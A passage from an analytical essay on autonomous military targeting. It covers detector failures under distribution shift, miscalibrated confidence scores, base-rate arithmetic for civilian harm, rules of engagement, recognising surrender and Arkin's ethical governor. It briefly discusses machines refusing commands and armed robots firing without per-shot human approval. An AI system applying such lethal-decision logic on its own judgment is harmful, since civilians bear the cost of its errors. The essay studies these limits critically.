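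*SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that detect surface landmines in pictures taken by drones and ground robots. The programs that did best on familiar terrain were not the ones that did best at new sites, and larger models did not consistently handle the change better. An army that chooses a detector by testing only on its own range may therefore buy the wrong one for use elsewhere. Model size is also limited by the robot's onboard chip, which has to run the software when there is no radio link.

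In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, recounts the best-known story about distribution shift. Engineers spent days training a robot's person detector on marines who walked around it. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot unnoticed, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. This is an old anecdote about an experimental system, and a current detector might well do better. But the marines needed no technical knowledge, only the idea of moving in a way the engineers had not filmed.

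### What a confidence score means

One might hope that the score would fall when a picture is unfamiliar, so that the threshold would filter out the mistakes. Often it does not, and the arithmetic helps to explain why. A common design first computes a raw number z for each label and then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score for label i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

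A network with three labels, "tank", "truck" and "car", might produce raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for a picture of a tractor. Its score for "tank" would then be 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 0.94. The formula only compares the labels with one another, so a high score can mean only that the tractor resembles a tank more than it resembles a truck or a car. Many detectors add a "background" label or score each label separately, which helps, but those scores also come from training on a limited set of pictures.

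A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match its success rate, so that about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. Uncalibrated scores are common. On the low-altitude photographs, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose for each detector the threshold that best balanced misses against false positives in clear conditions. The best thresholds were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.96, although the three detectors found almost the same share of people at those thresholds. A score of 0.5 would count as a person for only one of the three, so a soldier who sees "50%" needs to know which detector produced it.

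Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with actual results on a separate set of pictures. The correction holds only for conditions like those in that set, so distribution shift can still make the scores unreliable. In 2021 Defense One reported an extreme case in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental US program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. When given data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A cautious threshold of 0.85 would presumably have let most of those errors through.

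### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The most quoted figure in favour of machine perception comes from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. She also called this a three- to four-fold improvement, which fits only if the drones started near 20%.

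CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that the guidance comes from an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip. The software helps the operator recognise an object and lock on to it, then steers the drone over the last stretch, where a low-flying drone is most likely to lose its radio link and an unskilled pilot is most likely to miss. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukrainian developers retrain publicly available AI models on their own front-line data, which is the obvious remedy for distribution shift.

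According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, Bondar's study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and arms manufacturers. The hit rate therefore seems to be an estimate by people who use or sell the drones, not a trial result. A large improvement is still plausible, because radio jamming defeats so many drones whose pilots have to steer them all the way to the target.

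However, the figure is very weak evidence of how well drones identify targets, because it measures whether a drone reached the object it was aimed at, and a person had usually aimed it. A drone that was aimed at a civilian van and struck it would count as a hit. The Decoder also reports CSIS's finding that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself.

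Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in 2026 that automatic targeting could capture "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. Air Force Times, which published the interview, found that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to left the final decision to strike to a human operator. CSIS, by contrast, says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that the average recognition range in combat has risen from 300 metres to 1 kilometre. Matviyuk's estimate is probably more reliable for well-hidden targets, since he sells such systems and had no reason to understate their performance. Both accounts may be accurate for different targets and dates, and CSIS notes that the software needs constant retraining as the enemy changes its methods.

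### How the surroundings change the meaning of an alarm

Even without distribution shift, a detector could be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A hypothetical detector might flag 95% of combatants and wrongly flag 5% of civilians. This assumption is generous, because the detectors in the tests above only find people or identify vehicles and do not distinguish combatants from civilians.

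In a town of 1,000 people, 20 are combatants. The detector flags 19 of them, and also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people flagged, only 19, or about 28%, are combatants. Now move the detector to a front-line sector where 900 of 1,000 people are combatants. It flags 855 combatants and 5 civilians, so over 99% of those flagged are combatants. The general formula is

P(combatant, given a flag) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

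where p is the share of combatants among the people present (the *base rate*), s is the share of combatants that the detector flags, and f is the share of civilians that it flags.

A commander who attacked everyone the detector flagged in the town would kill more than two civilians for every combatant, even though the maker could truthfully advertise the detector as 95% accurate. To make 95% of the flags in the town correct, the maker would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%, or one civilian in 1,000. In the front-line sector, the same detector might be acceptable as it is, at least for pointing out people for a soldier to check, because there are far fewer civilians to flag. Each civilian there still faces a one-in-twenty chance of a false flag.

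If everyone were checked twice, the errors on the second look would be unlikely to be independent of those on the first, because a farmer flagged for a shovel that looked like a rifle will still be carrying the shovel a second later. If the errors were independent, about 18 combatants and two or three civilians in the town would be flagged twice, and 88% of the double flags would be correct. A second look helps more if it comes from another angle or another kind of sensor.

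The base rate is also hard to know. If a commander believes that half the people in an area are combatants, the formula gives a 95% chance that a flag is correct. If the true share is 2%, the chance is 28%, and the commander cannot tell from the detector's output which figure applies. Civilians returning to a village can change the share overnight. The 5% false positive rate is also unstable, as the twentyfold rise in false positives under glare illustrates. Some of the combatants whom the detector flags correctly may be wounded or trying to surrender, which the label does not record.

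### Failures that testing does not reveal

*Known Unknowns*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes the broadest case for caution. According to UNIDIR's summary (2021), an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. All four conditions are hard to meet in war.

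*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems. Data may be incomplete, as when a wall hides half of a group of people, or of low quality, as when fog blurs them. The data may also be false because an enemy has planted them, or may differ from the data used in development. Popular Science illustrates this last problem with a camera trained in the glare of a desert missile range that misinterprets the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning.

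Holland Michel's central claim is that such systems will certainly fail, but nobody can list all the ways in advance. If a test shows that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and nobody tested it on radiators, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the reading until after the shooting. In another of his examples, the error spreads when a reconnaissance drone wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians and troops who never see the underlying images act on the rating.

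Stored data can be wrong, just as live images can. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show the school. Former officials blamed people rather than AI. If they are right, the missile worked correctly and hit the point it was given, and the mistake was in a record that nobody had updated for years.

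UNIDIR's argument shows that the failure rate is above zero, but not how far above. Ordinary weapons also fail in unforeseen ways, and armies still use them. Some dangerous conditions are easy to recognise in advance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an aircraft can measure the light around it, so a drone could warn its operator or switch off its detector at dusk. No comparable instrument detects an unfamiliar style of camouflage or a farmer with an unusual tool. The argument is therefore strongest against robots used in varied places full of civilians, and weakest against a system like the Phalanx, which tracks a few kinds of object against an open sky.

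### Human mistakes and better sensors

Defenders of military robots reply that people misidentify targets too. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker, after a team had watched his car for hours on clear video and mistaken him for a bomber. They add that a robot can carry thermal cameras, radar and laser scanners, which detect things human senses cannot, and that it can wait for a better view because it has no life of its own to protect.

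Sensors can help a machine detect people and objects, but a soldier can use a thermal camera too, so a fair test gives both the same images. In Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are more than two years old, and the current version may be much better. The night photographs in *AegisBench* offer a rougher comparison. Human annotators had marked all 759 people in them, though they could take their time and were not under fire.

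Machines may become better than humans at identifying people and objects, and in clear conditions with familiar objects some probably already are. That would not settle how many errors an army should tolerate, or whether the human error rate is the right standard. Average scores are also an incomplete comparison, because people and machines make different mistakes. A tired sentry may miss a man in the shadows but is unlikely to mistake a tree for a man in broad daylight, as a detector can. Every robot running the same software will make the detector's mistake at the same tree.

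## Adjusting rules of engagement and the awareness it requires

Even a robot that labelled every person and vehicle correctly would still need to work out what its orders allow it to do about them. Those orders come in layers, and different people have the authority to change each one. Much of the disagreement over whether robots can adjust their rules of engagement persists because writers don't specify which layer has to change or who should change it.

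### How rules of engagement work

American forces start from a permanent set of orders that covers operations worldwide, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005). Much of it is classified, but Army lawyers reprint unclassified extracts in a handbook. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, refers readers to that reprint for the official definition of hostile intent.

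The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) says that rules of engagement are meant to pass guidance on the use of force from the President and the Secretary of Defense down to units, control the move from peace to war, and help with planning. It adds that they matter particularly when a commander may be unable to reach higher authority. The rules therefore partly substitute for a radio link, which is a difficulty for proposals to update a robot's rules by radio.

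By default, American troops may use force in self-defence. They may respond to a *hostile act*, which is an attack or other use of force against them or people they protect. They may also respond to *hostile intent*, when an attack is imminent, though not necessarily seconds away. A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile, as happens in open war. Troops may then attack its members as soon as they have identified them, without waiting for a threat, unless those members have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight.

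Self-defence and a declaration of hostility require different kinds of awareness. Troops facing a declared enemy need to know who someone is, for which a uniform or a type of tank may be enough, while troops acting in self-defence need to judge what someone is about to do. A uniformed man asleep in a truck is a target if a senior authority has declared his army hostile, but not if the troops who find him may fire only in self-defence.

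For each operation, commanders add *supplemental measures*. One might put a mosque off limits, and another might require a general's approval for artillery fire near a village. Junior officers seldom see the full rules, and troops never do. They get a much shorter version, often on a pocket-sized card.

Air defence crews also work under *weapons-control orders*, which a commander can change with a brief command. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" lets them fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Crews can therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under "free" but not under "tight". A robot could easily store the current order as a setting.

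American commanders can tighten rules of engagement more easily than they can loosen them. Commanders at every level may generally restrict their own troops further, though they must report restrictions on rules that the Secretary of Defense approved. To loosen a rule, they need approval from whoever imposed it, sometimes the Secretary or the President. A private at a checkpoint can't change the rules, but he can usually decline to shoot when they permit shooting but don't require it.

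Strictly speaking, robots are not part of this hierarchy. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that US policy puts the duty to follow the rules on the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon. "The robot's rules of engagement" is shorthand for the limits those people build into the robot or send to it.

### Three meanings of "modifying" the rules

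The claim that robots cannot modify their rules of engagement could refer to any of three abilities:

- *Rewriting* means changing the orders themselves, as when a commander learns that refugees are on the move and cancels a permission to fire on vehicles.
- *Recognition* means noticing on the spot which existing rule now applies. A soldier who was a target a minute ago drops his rifle and raises his hands, and he is now protected although nobody has issued a new order.
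- *Restraint* means holding fire although the rules permit it.

No single author clearly originated the claim. Major Daniel Davis, a US Army combat veteran, gave an early version of half of it in 2007, when he wrote that a machine cannot act on a commander's intent or "use initiative outside its programming". Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, quotes Davis in *Killing Made Easy*, a 2012 book chapter, and adds the other half. He argues that when fighters wear no uniform, knowing whom to kill takes situational awareness and a *theory of mind*, the ability to understand other people's intentions and predict what they will do. He had already connected awareness with telling fighters from civilians in a 2008 article.

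Sharkey was writing about recognition. Davis's "initiative" is closer to restraint, or to departing from a plan that no longer makes sense. The phrase "cannot modify its rules" seems to be a later, misleading summary of the two passages, since neither is about a robot that rewrites its orders.

The case against deployment moves quickly from poor awareness to inflexible rules. Written out in full, that part of it has five steps:

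1. Circumstances in war change in ways that alter what force is acceptable.
2. Adjusting to such changes takes comprehension and projection as well as perception.
3. Present robots have little of either.
4. So present robots cannot adjust their rules of engagement.
5. A weapon that cannot adjust is unsafe wherever circumstances are likely to change during its use.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but the last depends heavily on how long the weapon operates after a person has made the relevant judgement. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" systems, which make the final selection of a target, but only within narrow limits operators have already set. Little is likely to change in the last few seconds of a drone's flight, but the population around a robot that guards a position for 45 days, as one in Ukraine did under human control, may change several times. Robert Sparrow,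 a philosopher at Monash University, describes this difference as a "tight" or a "long" leash.

The middle steps depend on which ability is in question.

### A road, a column of families and a ceasefire

Suppose an armed robot guards a road between enemy-held villages and a defended town, and can fire without human approval for each shot. Its commander believes that the last civilians left the villages days ago. The enemy army is a declared hostile force, and the mission rules allow fire at any vehicle or group that comes past a burnt-out bus 800 metres away, because anyone still coming is presumed to be a soldier.

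Two armoured carriers pass the bus during the night. The robot has to detect and track them, but it needs almost no understanding, because the commander has already made the difficult judgement.

At dawn, eleven cars, a tractor with a trailer and about sixty people on foot come round the bend. The robot must now perceive details such as small figures among the tall ones, mattresses on the car roofs, empty hands, and a slow, ragged pace. A detector whose only labels are "person" and "vehicle" would report sixty people and twelve vehicles beyond the bus, which looks like a very large target under the mission rules.

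The robot must also understand that these are families in flight. This means the commander's belief was false, and the presumption no longer holds for anyone who comes down the road from now on. The families were never lawful targets, so the robot should hold fire without waiting for a new order. It must also anticipate what they will do. People running from shellfire may not stop for a machine in their path. They may speed up if a shell lands behind them, and warning shots could drive them into mined fields.

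Later that morning, two men with rifles walk past the bus in the middle of another group. They may be soldiers using the families as cover, or deserters, or villagers protecting their relatives. Even if they are soldiers, a burst of fire would probably hit the people around them.

If two armies agree on a local ceasefire from noon until six, between a river and a railway, a robot has to receive the message, read its clock and determine its position. Within that area and time, it may no longer attack declared enemies, but it may still defend people. An enemy truck that was a target at 11:59 may be coming to collect the wounded at 12:05. The robot also has to anticipate the effects of returning fire. A single shot at 12:10 may come from a unit that has not heard about the ceasefire, and a long burst in reply could end the truce.

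The ceasefire is the bigger political event, but it is much easier for a machine to handle because its area, start time and end time fit in a short message. Most soldiers would recognise the families at once, but nobody sends a message about them, so the robot would have to work out from what it detects that its orders no longer suit the situation.

Soldiers also get this wrong. In January 2005, American soldiers patrolling the Iraqi town of Tal Afar at dusk fired on a car that kept coming after warning shots. They killed a couple whose children were in the back seat.

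### Rewriting the orders

The argument fails if "adjusting" the rules of engagement means rewriting them. Nobody wants a sentry to do that, and a soldier on the same road would have no authority to cancel the mission rules either, so the argument would imply that every private is unsafe to deploy.

*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) argues that commanders can change rules and distribute them faster to robots than to soldiers in the middle of an operation. This is plausible because new rules for a battalion have to pass through briefings and probably a new card, and some tired soldiers will still remember the old version. A file reaches every connected robot in the same form. But an error in the file also reaches every robot, whereas soldiers who receive a strange order may ask about it.

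One remaining practical problem is a broken radio link, which would leave the robot on the road firing through the ceasefire. A partial remedy is to give permissive rules an expiry time. The robot would fall back to "weapons hold" after, say, thirty minutes unless its commander renewed the permission. But an enemy could then stop the robot from firing by jamming the link, and the people it protects might be harmed.

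Robots could also reduce the commander's own awareness. Commanders often learn from someone on the spot that a rule needs changing. If a robot replaces the only soldiers on the road, the commander may not hear about the families until it is too late.

Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional mission in which a robot does report back. An unmanned vehicle carrying a casualty detects that it is raising more dust than planned. It makes an adjustment that adds 2 to 3% to its travel time, which is within the limit its commander has delegated, and later reports that staying hidden requires a 7% detour. This works because travel time is a number that the vehicle can compare with a limit. An instruction to report anything that suggests the commander is mistaken about who is on the road is much harder to turn into a threshold, and it requires the same recognition that the critics say is missing.

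### Recognising hostile intent

The argument is strongest when it concerns recognition. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello argued in 2012 that robots face a new kind of problem when they move from battlefields that contain only fighters to places where civilians live, because there they have to attribute beliefs and intentions to people. Humans do this partly by consulting their own minds. A soldier who knows what fear makes him do can guess what it will make a stranger do. According to Guarini and Bello, a system without emotions could not predict people's feelings and actions in this way.

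In its report *Losing Humanity*, published the same year, Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother shouting and running after her two children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that the children are playing and their mother is afraid, but a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

This argument rules out only one way of predicting people. A doctor who has never had a panic attack can learn to recognise one, and AI models can learn regularities in human behaviour from text and video, whether or not they feel anything. They can now describe a photograph of a street and plausibly explain what the people in it are doing, which was far beyond any robot when Guarini and Bello wrote. It is much less clear how reliably such a model would work on a robot's own computer, from a few dozen pixels and against an enemy who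 is trying to deceive it, and there is little public evidence on this.

Interpreting context is a separate difficulty. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 3)*, notes that a soldier might infer that civilians are nearby from a well-kept child's bicycle or the smell of recently cooked food. Engineers could train a system to detect bicycles and even cooking, but they couldn't list in advance every object that might matter. The system would also have to interpret an object's condition and surroundings, since a rusty bicycle in a ruined yard suggests that no civilians are nearby. Sharkey gives the example of children forced to carry empty rifles, where a system that correctly recognizes the rifles is more likely to mistake the children for legitimate targets.

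Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine. They may freeze, run or show fear in ways they would not with a police officer, and the machine may classify that behaviour as a threat. Making robots better at inferring people's intentions would not fully remove this problem. A robot trained on footage of people facing human soldiers would then encounter behaviour outside its training data. Human Rights Watch is discussing police work, but the problem would apply equally to a family at a checkpoint.

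The organisation also thinks it unlikely that a machine could ever interpret context about people as well as a person does. Its arguments for this forecast are much stronger evidence that the task is difficult now than that it will always be impossible.

Lin and colleagues had considered a similar case in 2008 and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their example, a robot enters a building known to shelter terrorists, and a girl chasing a ball runs straight at it. They thought the robot might be less likely to shoot than a soldier full of adrenaline, because it would not overreact out of fear.

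Whether they are right depends on what the robot does when it cannot tell whether someone is a threat. If it holds fire by default until it identifies a weapon or an attack, the girl survives even though the robot cannot recognize a ball game. If it treats rapid approach as hostile intent, she dies despite the robot's calm. A cautious default can therefore make up for some of the missing understanding, but it also lets a real attacker run up to the robot just as easily.

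### Recognising surrender

A cautious default helps less with surrender, because a robot at war with a declared enemy may fire without any sign of a threat. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) treats surrender as a hard problem even for a robot that identifies soldiers perfectly. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act, and does not try to escape.

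Adjusting rules of engagement first requires perception. A robot might identify a soldier by finding a warm human shape within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it would also have to detect that he has put the weapon down, left cover and raised his hands. Surrender signals vary with the place and the type of unit, and a submarine crew, for example, cannot surrender by raising its hands.

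For Sparrow, these movements matter because they convey three intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and accept the enemy's control, intends others to notice this, and intends to make it so clear that failing to notice would be negligent or unreasonable. Once they have done that sincerely, they are no longer a lawful target.

Deceit makes the task harder. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is *perfidy*, a breach of the laws of war. If a robot spared everyone who raised his hands, enemy soldiers could do so whenever it came near and go back to fighting once it had passed. But a robot that learned to distrust the gesture would kill people who meant it. Detecting the trick after someone opens fire is fairly easy, but it is harder to decide whether to believe the same unit when it raises its hands again an hour later.

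Sparrow thought robots would struggle to recognize surrender for perhaps several decades. That now looks too long for recognizing the posture, at least in good light, since software can already estimate a person's posture from video. His point about judging sincerity holds up better. But soldiers cannot verify sincerity either, and they still take prisoners by controlling the situation, ordering the enemy to walk forward, lie down and show his hands.

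In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots after holding up a cardboard sign. People were operating the machines remotely and could read the sign. The case shows that people can use robots to accept a surrender, but it is not evidence that software could have recognised one.

### Loading the rules and making them objective

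Lin and colleagues make two claims about rules of engagement that seem to contradict each other. They write that programmers can load the rules for each mission, and that this raises no special ethical concerns as long as the rules are lawful. But they also write that the rules are too vague to program. For example, they ask whether minimising civilian harm forbids an attack that would kill more civilians than combatants, or even one that would kill half as many civilians as combatants.

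Both views can be right, because a robot can store a rule without being able to apply it. A programmer can enter "fire only on hostile intent" in a minute, but the instruction has no effect until other software can detect hostile intent. Sharkey makes the same point about "if civilian, do not shoot". The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and requires anyone in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian. A human can use that guidance, but it does not give a programmer a list of features to detect or a figure for how much doubt counts.

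Vagueness in rules of engagement also has a purpose. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, which Sharkey wrote with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman in 2013, cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's observation that these rules combine legal limits with political, strategic and public relations concerns, and often seem ambiguous to soldiers. Some of that ambiguity is bad drafting, but some of it leaves room for cases the drafters could not foresee, and making the rules more exact would remove that room.

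The best reply is to use robots only where the rules can be exact. Rob Trsek, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, proposes this in *Cutting the Cord* (2014). He accepts that a machine cannot "feel threatened" and may be unable to tell a terrorist in street clothes from a civilian, so he would use autonomous weapons for air-to-air combat and for strikes on pre-selected ground targets, where they would have to identify objects rather than people. Fighter pilots already attack aircraft 20 or 30 miles away, long before they can see them, based on radar signature, point of origin, flight profile and the lack of a friendly identification code, all of which software can also check.

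Another advantage, according to Trsek, is that a commander could set the required confidence for each type of target and know that every machine would apply it, which is impossible with a squadron of different pilots. If the confidence fell short, the weapon would not fire. Responsibility for the risk would move up to whoever chose the threshold.

He illustrates human error with a case from April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Soviet-made Hinds. The helicopters' identification equipment had the wrong settings, and the crew of the radar plane overhead knew about the helicopters but did not tell the pilots. A machine might have recognised the shapes correctly, but a program working through the same checklist would have received the same bad answers. The case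 is therefore a stronger argument for better image recognition than for objective rules.

On land, exact rules cover less than they appear to. The Atlantic Council describes a possible sequence in which a system matches a vehicle to a Russian rocket launcher in its database, a search of the perimeter rules out harm to civilians, and an algorithm confirms that the rules of engagement allow the shot. Ruling out harm to civilians is much harder than matching the vehicle, and calling that step a "search" hides the difficulty. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* gives the real example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals that its database does not list as friendly. The Harpy does not check whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a hospital.

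Another proposal would let robots attack only weapons, so people who drop their weapons would be relatively safe. Lin and colleagues find it worth considering. They also cite Sharkey's objection that a patrolling robot might mistake an ice cream cone for a weapon if a child pointed it at the robot.

In *Out of the Loop*, a reply to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters may still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in a remote stretch of desert. Someone must then make sure the area stays clear of civilians, as the commander on the road thought he had done.

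### The hard proportionality problem

Even if the robot on the road has correctly identified the two riflemen as enemy soldiers, it still has to determine whether killing them would cause excessive civilian harm. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* divides this task in two. The *easy proportionality problem* is choosing the weapon, angle and moment that minimise harm once someone has decided to attack. Computers may well do this better than people, since it involves blast radii, distances and the positions of bystanders. The *hard proportionality problem* is deciding whether to attack at all.

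The hard problem is difficult to solve by calculation because civilian deaths and military value have no common unit. A good simulation could estimate that a burst of fire would probably kill three villagers. But the value of stopping two riflemen depends on what they would do next, whether a larger attack is coming, and how the villages would react to the deaths. It might be large before an assault and close to nothing an hour before a ceasefire. Sharkey and Suchman therefore want a responsible commander with experience and adequate situational awareness to make the judgement.

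They define that awareness more broadly than Endsley does, as an understanding of political, cultural, economic and demographic factors as well as military ones. Few privates have this understanding, so armies reserve many decisions that require it for senior officers, who may set a limit in advance, such as requiring troops to seek approval for any strike likely to kill a civilian. A robot could follow the same limit if it could estimate the number of civilians at risk.

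The difficulty of comparing values is therefore a good reason for people to make the comparison, but a weaker reason to keep robots out of every attack that requires one. A limit set in advance may no longer be right if the target's military value later falls, as it does on the road when the ceasefire approaches.

### Holding fire when the rules permit it

The written rules describe restraint less than the other abilities soldiers need. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls a mission in Afghanistan in which a young girl walked round his team's hiding place and reported its position to enemy fighters. He writes that killing her would have been legal because the law sets no minimum age for combatants. The soldiers called for extraction and moved. When they later discussed what they could have done differently, nobody suggested shooting her.

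A robot that only followed the law might have fired. Scherer treats it as an open question whether a spotter participates directly enough in fighting to lose protection, which suggests that the law is less settled than Scharre's account implies. The example is still relevant, because a programmer who read the law as Scharre does would have built a machine that kills a child whom no one on the team wanted to kill.

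Engineers could and should add a rule against shooting children. But soldiers often hold back in cases that nobody thought to list, such as Sharkey's example of insurgents burying their dead. They may also hold back because an enemy looks lost, or to avoid starting a fight in a quiet sector. Restraint can also be a mistake, as when a spared enemy kills someone the next day.

Restraint can include refusing a direct order. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a future machine should refuse commands that breach the law or the rules of engagement. Lin and colleagues count such refusals as a possible advantage of robots, but a machine with poor awareness would sometimes refuse for bad reasons.

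The main reply in defense of robots is that they can take the risk of waiting. Lin and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must try to reduce the risk to civilians even if this increases the risk to themselves. That is understandably hard for people but should be easier for a robot that is, in Lin and colleagues' phrase, "literally selfless".

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let p be the probability that a person approaching the robot is an attacker. Let W be the harm done by killing someone innocent, and L the harm that a shot would prevent if the person is an attacker. Holding fire costs pL on average, and shooting costs (1 − p)W. Shooting does less harm only if pL is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

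p > W / (W + L)

A lone sentry who values his own life as much as a stranger's has L equal to W, so his threshold is 50%. If only the robot is at risk, and its loss counts for a hundredth of a life, the threshold rises to about 99%. A robot with fairly poor judgement could then still be safer for passers-by than a good soldier, because it could let almost everyone it was unsure about come closer.

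The advantage disappears when the robot protects other people. If ten soldiers are asleep behind it and an attacker would kill them all, L is ten times W and the threshold falls to about 9%. Under the formula, the robot should then shoot someone who is very probably harmless, which would violate the duty to presume that a person is a civilian. To comply, an army would have to set a higher threshold and accept more risk to its sleeping soldiers, but it might be reluctant to do so because it put the robot there to protect them.

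Waiting also helps only if it produces better information. On the road, ten more seconds would bring the families close enough for the camera to resolve their faces and luggage, but the delay would help much less in determining whether the two riflemen intended to fight.

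## Software built to apply rules of engagement

A robot that should hold fire when in doubt needs software that uses its orders to decide whether to take each shot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known example. He proposed it to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and won a three-year grant of $300,000, though he told *Communications of the ACM* that it had been "a hard sell". In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reported to the Army that the project had produced an artificial "conscience" for robots. Researchers have since begun to test large language models, which learn from text rather than from programmed rules, on similar decisions.

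### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's design separates the software that proposes an attack from the software that permits it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call the permitting part an *ethical governor*, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. An attack has to pass through these steps:

1. The perception software gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. Below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better view.
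2. The control software proposes a response, such as releasing a missile.
3. An evidence generator converts sensor data, maps and mission data into short statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
4. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator.
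5. The governor then turns to a list of obligations, which come from the rules of engagement for the mission. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, it blocks it.
6. A search program looks for the weapon and release point that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If it finds no acceptable combination, the robot does not fire.

In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

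D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ H

where D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and H means that the expected harm is acceptable. Arkin's own formula states the goal more generally:

{∀ρ | ρ ∉ P_l-unethical}

The formula requires every response the robot carries out, ρ, to lie outside P_l-unethical, the set of all unethical lethal responses. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of course slides, reproduces the definition from Arkin's 2009 book, under which lethal responses are ethical if they satisfy every constraint drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement in all "discernible" situations. The word "discernible" limits the definition considerably, because it excludes situations the robot cannot make out.

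Requiring an obligation to attack is unusual, since soldiers may generally shoot whenever their rules permit it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is not enough for a machine, partly because an explicit obligation shows who authorised the killing. Before a mission, the operator has to read every obligation and tick a box to accept it. Requiring an obligation makes the robot stricter than a soldier in one respect, but it also removes the soldier's freedom to hold back. The software attacks whenever an obligation applies, no prohibition does, and the expected harm is acceptable. Someone has to anticipate any further grounds for mercy and write them down as prohibitions.

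### A funeral and a convoy

In one demonstration, an unmanned aircraft flies a fixed route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. In one of these zones it finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The control software proposes an attack, as it does in these tests for every enemy it identifies. The evidence generator then reports that the aircraft has identified the target and that the target is near a cultural landmark, because the designers had classed the cemetery as one. One prohibition has the form

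TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

where "discriminated" means identified and "prox" is short for proximity. Both statements are true, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack and tells the commander why.

The rule applies to places marked on a map as cemeteries, whether or not anyone there is mourning. The outcome resembles the restraint of soldiers who leave insurgents to bury their dead, one of Sharkey's examples. But if the same men buried a comrade in an unmarked open field, this prohibition would not apply, and the software could go on to choose a weapon.

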